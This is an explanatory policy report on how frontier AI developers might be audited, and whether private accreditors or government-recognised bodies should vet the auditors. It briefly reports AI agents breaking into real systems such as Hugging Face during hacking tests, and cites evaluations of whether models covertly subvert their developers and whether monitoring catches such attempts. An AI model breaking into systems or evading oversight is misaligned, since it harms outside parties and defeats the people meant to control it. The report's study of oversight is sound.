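# Voluntary accreditation and government-recognised audit bodies for frontier AI developers

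## What auditing, accreditation and government recognition mean

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is a check by outsiders on whether its claims, controls or systems meet a stated standard, and it ends in a finding. This report concerns frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of them have promised to let outsiders examine their safety work, and American legislators are deciding whether public authorities should vet or license those outsiders. Some people want private bodies to use their own reputations to vouch for auditors or developers, much as private associations once did for American hospitals and universities. Others want a public authority to recognise each audit body, supervise it and withdraw that recognition if necessary. Still others want the state to examine the developers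 itself.

Outside audits became urgent in 2026 because AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing their hacking skills. In July, agents under test at OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that led to a wave of similar admissions, including one about an Australian government website. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face breach. Because the break-ins happened during the developers' own tests, it became harder to argue that developers should test their models alone. Chief executives of the leading companies then committed to outside auditors, according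 to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, though legislators had been calling for tests before release for some years.

### The vocabulary

Journalists, companies and legislators use the field's terms loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose contributors include staff of organisations that test AI models, offers usable definitions. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. In an audit, which is more demanding, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the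 organisation meets the applicable standards.

A developer's safety framework is a published document that explains how it will identify and limit severe risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to restrict any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. A test of how often the model succeeds at such attacks is an evaluation. An auditor would check whether the company ran the test properly, whether managers saw the result and whether they imposed the restriction.

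Organisations that test models and safety measures, such as METR and Apollo Research, are usually called evaluators, and only some of their work amounts to an audit. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, which ITPro also describes, cover a wide range of work. Apollo Research will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly works against its developers, which is close to an audit. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

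Certification is a formal statement, issued after a successful audit, that a product or organisation met a particular standard. Accreditation has two meanings. For American hospitals and universities, it means that a private body, the accreditor, has inspected and approved the institution. In technical standards, it means that a body has approved an auditor as competent to check others. This second kind of accreditation gives no information about the companies the auditor later examines.

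Accreditation in the technical sense already exists in AI. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it had become an accredited assessor for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. AIUC first accredited Sensiba provisionally, then granted full accreditation after a "witness audit", in which it watched Sensiba audit Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service. The accreditation is a judgement of Sensiba, not of Cresta. The same company, AIUC, launched the standard, accredits the assessors and runs the technical tests that precede each certificate. The source is a press release, and AIUC-1 covers individual agents that businesses deploy, which is a much narrower scope than a frontier developer.

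Public authorities can register, designate or license auditors. Registration puts an auditor on an official list, sometimes on condition that it accepts rules of conduct. California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, creates such a registry, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Designation involves a judgement of competence. Under California's SB 813, which Newsom signed the same day, a state agency will designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Licensing goes further, because an auditor without a licence may not do the licensed work. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from the US House of Representatives, would have the federal government license and oversee the IVOs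 that large developers would have to retain, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

Even a single statute can use these terms inconsistently. Legislators replaced "registration" with "designation" when they amended SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), but the enacted text still contains a clause about what an IVO must do "to register" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Government recognition is a convenient term for the stronger forms, in which a public authority formally decides that an auditor or accreditor is fit for its work and keeps the power to withdraw that decision.

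### The chain from developer to government

People who rely on an audit usually cannot inspect the developer, and often cannot judge the auditor either, so they have to trust a chain of organisations. The developer makes claims about its models and safeguards, and an auditor examines those claims. Another body vets the auditor by accrediting, designating or licensing it. A government may supervise that body or give its approvals legal force. Desai (2026) takes up the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, an article on the audit promises that AI companies made to the White House. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

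Some chains of oversight are short. AIUC's ends with a private company, and in California a state body, the Government Operations Agency, will vet auditors directly. Brundage and colleagues propose a longer chain, in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation and the government would have the final say over the non-profit's standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

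In state examination, the government does the work itself, without private intermediaries. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which developers fixed problems that those tests found, but they still favour private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility needed.

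Adding layers of oversight does not necessarily make audits more reliable, because each extra body can make mistakes or come to depend on the industry it oversees. A body that vets auditors too laxly also gives weak audits official standing.

### Five questions about any scheme

Audit schemes differ in whether the developer must undergo an audit, who writes the standard, who vets the auditor, who chooses and pays the auditor, who sees the findings, and what consequences the findings have. These details describe a scheme far better than a label such as "independent".

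Illinois has gone furthest in making audits mandatory. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Where audits are formally voluntary, developers can still come under pressure to accept them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements, which would make an audit hard to refuse for a developer that hopes to sell to those governments.

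An auditor measures a developer against a standard, which developers may help to write. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories will meet regularly to establish standards. In Illinois, an act lists subjects that a developer's framework must address, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, but the developer writes the framework, according to the official synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A company could therefore cover the required subjects with an undemanding framework and follow it faithfully.

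An authority can vet auditors in advance, or legislators can write conditions into the law and leave the developer to find an auditor who meets them. California chose advance vetting, and its agency must draw up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports. Illinois relies on conditions, which according to DLA Piper include independence and appropriate experience. The official synopsis says the state agency will handle reports and issue guidance, but doesn't mention approving auditors.

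Most existing and proposed schemes are auditee-pays, meaning the developer chooses and pays its own assessor. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the accord's signatories agreed in early December to "hire an external auditor" by the end of 2026. SB 813 permits an IVO to accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses if payment does not depend on the result. In Illinois, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft; the developer still hires the auditor.

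The audience for audit findings ranges from a company's own directors to the general public. Under the accord, an independent committee of the board receives the auditor's reports. According to Carahsoft's summary, Illinois developers must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. California's SB 813 requires IVOs to report to the state each year on their own methods and funding, but it does not require publication of what they find at a particular developer.

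Consequences also vary, and the strongest is deeming, a rule under which a private body's approval counts as proof that a company has met a legal requirement. SB 813 gives an audit much less weight. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant evidence, which the other side can contest.

Whether an audit is voluntary for the developer is a separate choice from whether government recognises the auditor. The federal draft uses the one combination of these choices found in neither the accord nor the two state laws.

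| | No public authority approves the auditor | A public authority approves the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer may decline an audit** | White House Accord (a promise, with no legal force) | California's SB 813 |
| **Developer must undergo an audit** | Illinois's SB 315 | Great American AI Act (discussion draft only) |

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". It is voluntary for developers, but an auditor that wants the state's designation has to meet the state's requirements.

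### Where the positions part

Supporters and opponents of government recognition disagree first about whether trust in voluntary audits lasts. Developers have reasons to seek credible audits, since customers, investors and insurers want assurance they cannot obtain themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may instead stage tests to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. By contrast, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

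Views also differ on what government recognition adds. A public authority can exclude a dishonest auditor from a whole jurisdiction, which a private accreditor can do only if developers and customers care about its approval. But recognition also fixes criteria, and BSA, a software industry association, called a California-specific framework for independent verification organisations premature even after legislators had confirmed that no developer would have to hire one.

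People who otherwise agree differ over how evaluators should be paid. Bauer-Kahan said that some evaluators are careful about what they say because they hope the developer will "let us back in" for further work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared developers paying evaluators to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for a rating. She would have companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Evaluators can also depend on developers for resources other than fees. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

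Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records. They observe that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers who grant more access usually do so through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers have legitimate reasons to guard some of their internal material, because a thief or saboteur could use it too.

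The dispute that bears most directly on accreditation is whether AI audits are mature enough for it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and judge the top two not yet feasible. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. An accreditor needs an agreed idea of what a competent audit is before it can separate good auditors from bad ones. In the United States, there is little time to reach that agreement. California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois begin on the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

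## The case for voluntary accreditation

A private scheme could start before either of those dates, because it needs no statute. The accreditor would adopt standards, examine applicants and name those that pass. Its approval would carry only as much weight as customers, insurers and the public gave it. No such body yet approves frontier developers, so the case for one rests on argument, the White House Accord, and private schemes for narrower kinds of AI.

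### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, on 29 September 2026. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips others use to train their models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

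The signatories promised four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. The text singles out cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
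- An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

According to an article in the National Law Review, the Accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence test, testing methods or duty to publish results. No federal agency supervises compliance, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty, although Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Desai points out that two developers could both keep the promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might even hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. The signatories themselves acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

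Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said after its first meeting that it had set out "a protocol and path" for putting the Accord into effect, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). In November OpenAI presented its agreements with four evaluators as support for its Accord commitments.

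The commitments were given deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI). Besides promising to hire an auditor by 31 December, each company agreed to form its internal team by that day and to have "minimum internal standards" for its controls by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. An auditor could therefore begin work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls the auditor is meant to assess. In the September text the auditor's job is to assess a company's controls, but in the December statement it is to "monitor model safety", which is a much larger task.

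Three of the signatories had already begun work on a more permanent body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with other large developers on common standards. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors would make it an accreditor in the technical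 sense.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel its members. Nobody has yet set out what SAFA could do to a developer that ignored it. SAFA's founders had also wanted a federal role, so the purely private route was a fallback for them. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

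### Expertise and speed

Supporters of private accreditation argue that the people who understand frontier models work in the industry or in a few small non-profits close to it. According to the National Law Review article, developers "possess technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may not have". Industry insiders doubt that the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the expertise or money to examine the newest models properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). SAFA's planners have considered Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit evaluator METR, as a scientific adviser.

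Those doubts come from the industry that CAISI tests, and a legislature can fix a funding shortage. The field is also so small that its experts hold posts on several sides at once. Paul Christiano, who is also on SAFA's list, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, though some people on the list had not yet been approached. An accreditor that recruited from this circle would often ask people to judge former colleagues. Supporters can reply that an informed examiner with declared conflicts will find more than an outsider with none. Desai would have assessors disclose commercial relationships before work begins and submit to independent quality review. She adds that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals understand internal controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified for the whole job. AIUC and the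 American accountants' institute (AICPA) have tried to combine these skills in a joint offering, which pairs an accountant's examination of a company's controls with AIUC's technical tests of its AI agents. Assessors repeat the technical tests every quarter.

This premise is persuasive about who should test models but less relevant to who should vet the testers, since an official can find that an auditor hid a fee or falsified a report without knowing how to test a model.

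One argument for voluntary accreditation is that a private body can revise its standards whenever its members agree, while a rule specifying technical safeguards may be obsolete soon after it takes effect. The timetables give this some support. The Accord's signatories gave themselves four months to adopt minimum standards, whereas California's agency has until 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors. The EU postponed its requirements for certain high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Meanwhile BSI, the British standards body, began a pilot assessment of biometric systems such as face recognition, which fall under those requirements.

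But BSI's pilot follows a procedure laid down in the EU's AI Act, so the private body moved quickly by applying a public rule. The National Law Review article argues that a legal duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay useful much longer than a rule about how to build a model. It suggests that regulators could set minimum standards for auditors' independence while companies and evaluators settle the technical details. The need for speed is therefore a reason to keep technical detail out of legislation, but not a reason to oppose public recognition of auditors, whose basic duties of honesty and independence change slowly. A private body can also relax its standards as quickly as it tightens them, with fewer people watching.

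### Candour

On this view, developers will show more to a body that cannot punish them. An engineer who suspects that a safeguard is failing can tell a private examiner without handing evidence to a prosecutor. Clayton expressed a version of this idea when he called for dialogue between companies and government that is "candid and comprehensive" without "holding people back" (quoted in MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). OpenAI has offered its evaluators source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, though no statute required this.

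It is unclear how much of that openness came from trust. OpenAI announced the access just after California sued it, and ITPro said the company had acted under political pressure. Clayton also wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and his task force is considering mandatory incident reports. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents, during tests, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. A government can obtain evidence that a company would prefer to withhold, while a private accreditor can only ask for it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation that lawyers expect to compel testimony and documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

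Supporters could answer that companies under compulsion hand over documents their lawyers have reviewed, and rarely reveal their engineers' doubts. They are probably partly right. But what a developer shares with an examiner may still never reach the public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's terms bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

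The premise also conflicts with the claim that markets will reward approval. If a certificate wins contracts and lowers insurance premiums, losing it is a punishment, which again gives the developer a reason to hide its failures. If losing it has no consequences, the developer can speak freely but has little reason to improve. An accreditor can reduce the conflict, but not remove it, by giving a developer time to correct a fault before withdrawing approval.

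### Insurers and large customers

Miles Brundage has argued that markets could make audits normal without a mandate. He led policy research at OpenAI and then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes three possible sources of market pressure. A large company that runs critical operations on an AI model might refuse to buy without an audit. An insurer that covers businesses against interruption might require an evaluation of the models they depend on. Insurers that cover the developers themselves could also demand audits directly, and Brundage said that "insurance moves fast." However, the proposal he wrote with Dreksler and others gives government the final say on standards.

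There is some evidence of demand. BSI cites a survey in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. But BSI sells such validation, and these leaders might still buy tools that had not been validated. AIUC, which helps fund AVERI, also gains if insurers come to expect audits.

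Relying on buyers to demand accreditation has a weakness, because buyers care most about harm to themselves. No purchasing clause in a contract between OpenAI and a bank would have protected Hugging Face from the July break-in. Insuring the developer's liability helps more, because the insurer pays when the developer harms a third party. But the insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $100 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one, so the premium gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Insurers can also exclude AI losses from their policies instead of auditing developers.

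Liability law determines which risks this mechanism covers. The Super Intelligence Force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for the damage their systems cause. If courts make developers pay for such damage, the developers' insurers will have good reason to inspect them. If not, Brundage's argument will hold mainly for ordinary business risks, such as a customer-service agent that gives wrong refunds, and much less for the severe risks that prompted the Accord.

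### Judging a developer by its own framework

A private accreditor starting now could assess frontier developers the way American university accreditors traditionally assess universities, by asking whether they achieve the missions they set themselves. A developer's safety framework is the nearest thing it has to a mission. The accreditor would ask whether the framework is clear enough to check, whether the company has the staff and authority to carry it out, and whether the company did what it promised.

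Assessing companies against standards they set themselves spares the accreditor from having to settle disputed questions, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much. It also suits companies as different as Nvidia and Anthropic. Under the Accord, an external auditor already assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

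Every signatory has promised to have controls that ensure its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An accreditor examining this promise would have to use the company's own procedures to turn it into specific points to check: which models and tests the controls cover, what counts as unexpected access, who receives an alert, and who can stop the test.

The accreditor could then read the logs of past tests, check whether staff acted on a sample of alerts, and plant some forbidden attempts of its own. If the monitoring system caught all 50 planted attempts, the accreditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than about 6 per cent of attempts of that kind. (If the true miss rate were 6 per cent, the chance of catching all 50 would be 0.94 to the power of 50, or a little under 5 per cent.) The accreditor could therefore conclude that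 the controls existed on the dates it examined, that staff responded to alerts, and that the system reliably caught the kinds of attempt it had planted.

The accreditor could not conclude that the models had made no other attempts. A miss rate just under 6 per cent would let through about 12 of every 200 real attempts, and a capable model might try something the accreditor had not thought of. Apollo faces the same difficulty at OpenAI, where it will assess the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Clean logs support that claim only if the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which is another claim Apollo will assess. The accreditor also could not vouch for the next model, which may be better at concealment, or say that the promise was strict enough.

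Whether a company passes an audit after a breach may depend on the wording of its commitment. If it must "ensure" that its models do not break into other systems, a single breach like the one at Hugging Face means it failed. The Accord's general commitment is to controls "designed to ensure" that technology behaves as intended and that the company promptly finds and resolves problems. Under that wording, a company that quickly noticed a breach and repaired the fault might pass.

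A developer can exploit mission-based accreditation by writing easy commitments. If one company promises to stop any test within an hour of an alert and does so 90 times out of 100, while another promises to "review alerts periodically" and does, the accreditor would record a failing only at the first, although the first is almost certainly safer. Over time, companies would learn to promise less. They can also write conditions into a framework that let them lower their standards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to acknowledge any change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An accreditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed those steps, and would then have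 to approve the lower standard.

The usual remedy is a minimum standard, under which the accreditor requires every framework to cover certain risks, state thresholds that an outsider can test, and give notice and reasons before any weakening. But the accreditor then has to decide what a minimally adequate commitment is, which is the judgement that the mission-based method was meant to avoid. SAFA might supply such a standard, since its planners want it to set benchmarks for promises the companies have already made. But those companies would also decide how demanding the benchmarks are. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of openly released models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, and some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to their entry.

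The compulsory audits in Illinois share this weakness. Universities have had the same problem for longer, but a student who finds a university's mission too modest can usually apply elsewhere, while people whom a frontier model might harm have no such choice.

### Schemes already running

Private bodies already accredit or certify AI in narrower fields. Two of the best known are in American health care. URAC, a non-profit that accredits insurers, pharmacies and other health organisations, opened an accreditation for health care AI in 2025, with one track for developers of health tools and another for organisations that use them. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use that year with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, and launched a voluntary certification in 2026. BSI, which already certifies AI management systems,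 launched three assessments in October 2026.

| Scheme | Whom or what it approves | What the assessor looks at |
|---|---|---|
| URAC health care AI accreditation | Developers and users of health AI | Governance and risk management of AI in health care |
| Joint Commission AI certification | Hospitals and other care providers that use AI | Whether the provider governs and monitors its AI tools responsibly |
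| BSI biometric assessment (pilot) | High-risk biometric systems under the EU's AI Act | Technical documents, quality management and, where relevant, data sets |
| BSI performance assessment | Finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots | Correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity |
| BSI risk-management assessment | A particular AI product, model or system | How well the developer identifies and controls its risks |
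| BSI certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations | The management system through which they govern AI |

The health schemes concern the use of AI in care. A hospital can earn the Joint Commission's certificate by buying its tools carefully, training its staff and watching for errors, but it cannot find out whether a tool's underlying model could carry out a cyberattack. BSI's performance assessment concentrates on the finished application, including the customer's own data and safeguards, because that is what the customer needs to know about. The biometric pilot is also limited by law, because BSI is not yet a notified body, the EU's term for a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. For now, BSI can only help companies prepare for the formal assessment.

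BSI's risk-management assessment could in principle cover a frontier model. It is based on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, both of which let the organisation decide how much risk to accept. A certified developer could still set its own limit for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a related accredited certification, to ISO/IEC 42001, from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. That certificate is evidence that the company has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for reviewing them. Schellman did not have to test whether Anthropic's models could break out of a test environment, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of them had breached real organisations during its own evaluations.

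## The case for government-recognised audit bodies

A private accreditor can check whether a developer keeps its promises, but it has no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Supporters of government recognition therefore want a public authority to set the aim and decide who may conduct audits, while they expect private specialists to do most of the examining.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of the frontier developer Anthropic, published a scheme of this kind in December 2019. A law journal published a much revised version in 2026. Hadfield was also one of four experts who advised California on the proposals it released that November.

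### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that legislators cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements as fast as AI changes, a problem it calls the technical deficit. Industry bodies can write the requirements instead, but the paper argues that this creates a democratic deficit, because they then decide questions that citizens should settle through politics, such as how far to trade safety for faster innovation. In the EU's AI Act, for example, legislators wrote general duties, the European Commission can ask private standards bodies to supply the detail, and the law presumes that a company following the resulting standards complies. Voluntary principles are plentiful but weak. One count cited in the paper found 634 programmes of principles, codes and standards by 2019, none of which a government could directly enforce.

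Their alternative has five steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a measure, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence and must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law obliges developers to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but each developer chooses which one.
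4. The chosen regulator writes requirements, monitors the developer and can penalise violations.
5. The government audits the regulators against the outcome and removes those that fail.

The private body in this scheme audits its clients, makes rules for them and can punish them. Suppose the government decided that no model under test should enter an outside computer system without the owner's permission. One licensed regulator might send engineers to approve every test environment by hand. Another might write software that monitors traffic from the tests and cuts any connection a model makes to an outside address. Legislators would not have to choose between these methods. If the software worked as well as the engineers and delayed research less, developers would switch to it, and their fees would pay for the next improvement. Hadfield and Clark give this investment as a key reason for their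 proposal, since they doubt that the public sector would build such tools.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier paper by the same pair, describes a market in which private regulators compete for clients on matters such as cost and convenience, but not on quality, meaning how far they achieve the public's goals. The licence is supposed to hold quality constant. This only works if officials can distinguish a regulator that achieves the goals at low cost from one that is cheap because it checks less.

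### Judging a regulator by its results

Where failures are common, officials can tell which regulators are more effective. A large bank handles millions of payments, so a government could compare the fraud rates of two regulators' clients within weeks.

Catastrophic failures of AI are rare, and there are few frontier developers. Suppose a regulator oversees three developers for five years, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that the regulator has a clean record is 0.99 to the power of 15, or about 86 per cent. For a much worse regulator, whose three developers each have a 3 per cent chance a year, it is 0.97 to the power of 15, or about 63 per cent. A government that judged by results would, more often than not, see two clean records and renew both licences.

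Officials could instead count events that happen more often, such as escapes from test environments or alerts that staff ignored, but someone would have to report them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. The break-in at Hugging Face would not obviously count. Governor Newsom asked for advice on adding such events in his executive order of 18 September, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Licensing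 auditors by results would therefore require broad incident reporting too.

A small market creates a further difficulty. If only three bodies hold licences, officials will hesitate to remove one, because its clients would have only two others to choose from. A regulator that fines a developer may also lose that developer to a competing regulator. Hadfield and Clark leave governments to write rules that promote competition while protecting the integrity of regulation. Such rules could require a developer to explain to the state why it is changing regulator. Hadfield and Clark also expect regulators to operate across borders, holding licences from several states or countries, with governments recognising each other's tests. That would enlarge the market and spare developers a different examiner in each place.

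Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in every circumstance. Clark is recommending a cost to his own employer, Anthropic, which would be one of the companies required to buy regulation, although a developer may well prefer to choose its regulator.

### Fathom's legal reward

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, has proposed a version that relies on a reward. One of its speakers, Mansbach, described it at an event summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A government would authorise a marketplace of IVOs to assess outcomes such as child safety, data privacy, and whether people can control and interpret a system. Mansbach wants private verifiers for much the same reason as Hadfield and Clark, arguing that governments lack the speed and technical capacity to do the work through traditional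 regulation.

A verified developer would receive a "rebuttable presumption" that it had met a heightened standard of care. Ordinarily, someone who sues a company for negligence has to prove that it failed to take reasonable care. With the presumption, the court would start by assuming that the developer was careful, and the injured person would have to produce evidence that it was not.

The two proposals differ on penalties. Hadfield and Clark's regulators can punish their clients directly, and every developer must have a regulator. In Fathom's scheme, the main pressure on developers is the prospect of going to court without the presumption. Fathom's approach is easier for companies to accept, and it gives them a reason to seek verification before any law requires it.

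But a presumption leaves injured people worse off when an auditor makes a mistake. If an IVO wrongly approves a dangerous system, anyone the system harms has to prove the developer was careless, using evidence that mostly sits inside the company. A lax auditor would also fail to deter the developer under a system of fines, but a presumption weakens the injured person's case as well. Fathom's scheme therefore needs stricter supervision of auditors than a scheme whose approvals have no legal effect.

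### What SB 813 contains

California legislators considered a presumption of this kind. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, the 2025 draft of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. A developer whose model was certified when someone was injured would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

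The bill changed several times after that. A 2026 draft analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety. Legislators dropped the commission too, but some summaries still describe it as part of the law, including one that GovBuddy prints above the final text.

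| | 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the private body** | Attorney general, for renewable three-year terms | Government Operations Agency, with no fixed term |
| **What the body does** | Certifies models and applications, and withdraws certificates | Assesses risks; the law creates no certificate |
| **Risks the law names** | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; model autonomy and exfiltration | None |
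| **Annual report** | Includes whether tests and safeguards are adequate | Covers the body's own methods, governance and funding |
| **Effect in a lawsuit** | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care, unless the claimant rebuts this | An audit is one relevant fact |

Under the enacted law, an applicant for IVO status must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable measures of them, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. A company may not manage the auditor or control its conclusions.

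Auditors are not financially independent of the developers they audit. The ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still replace the auditor the next year after a harsh one.

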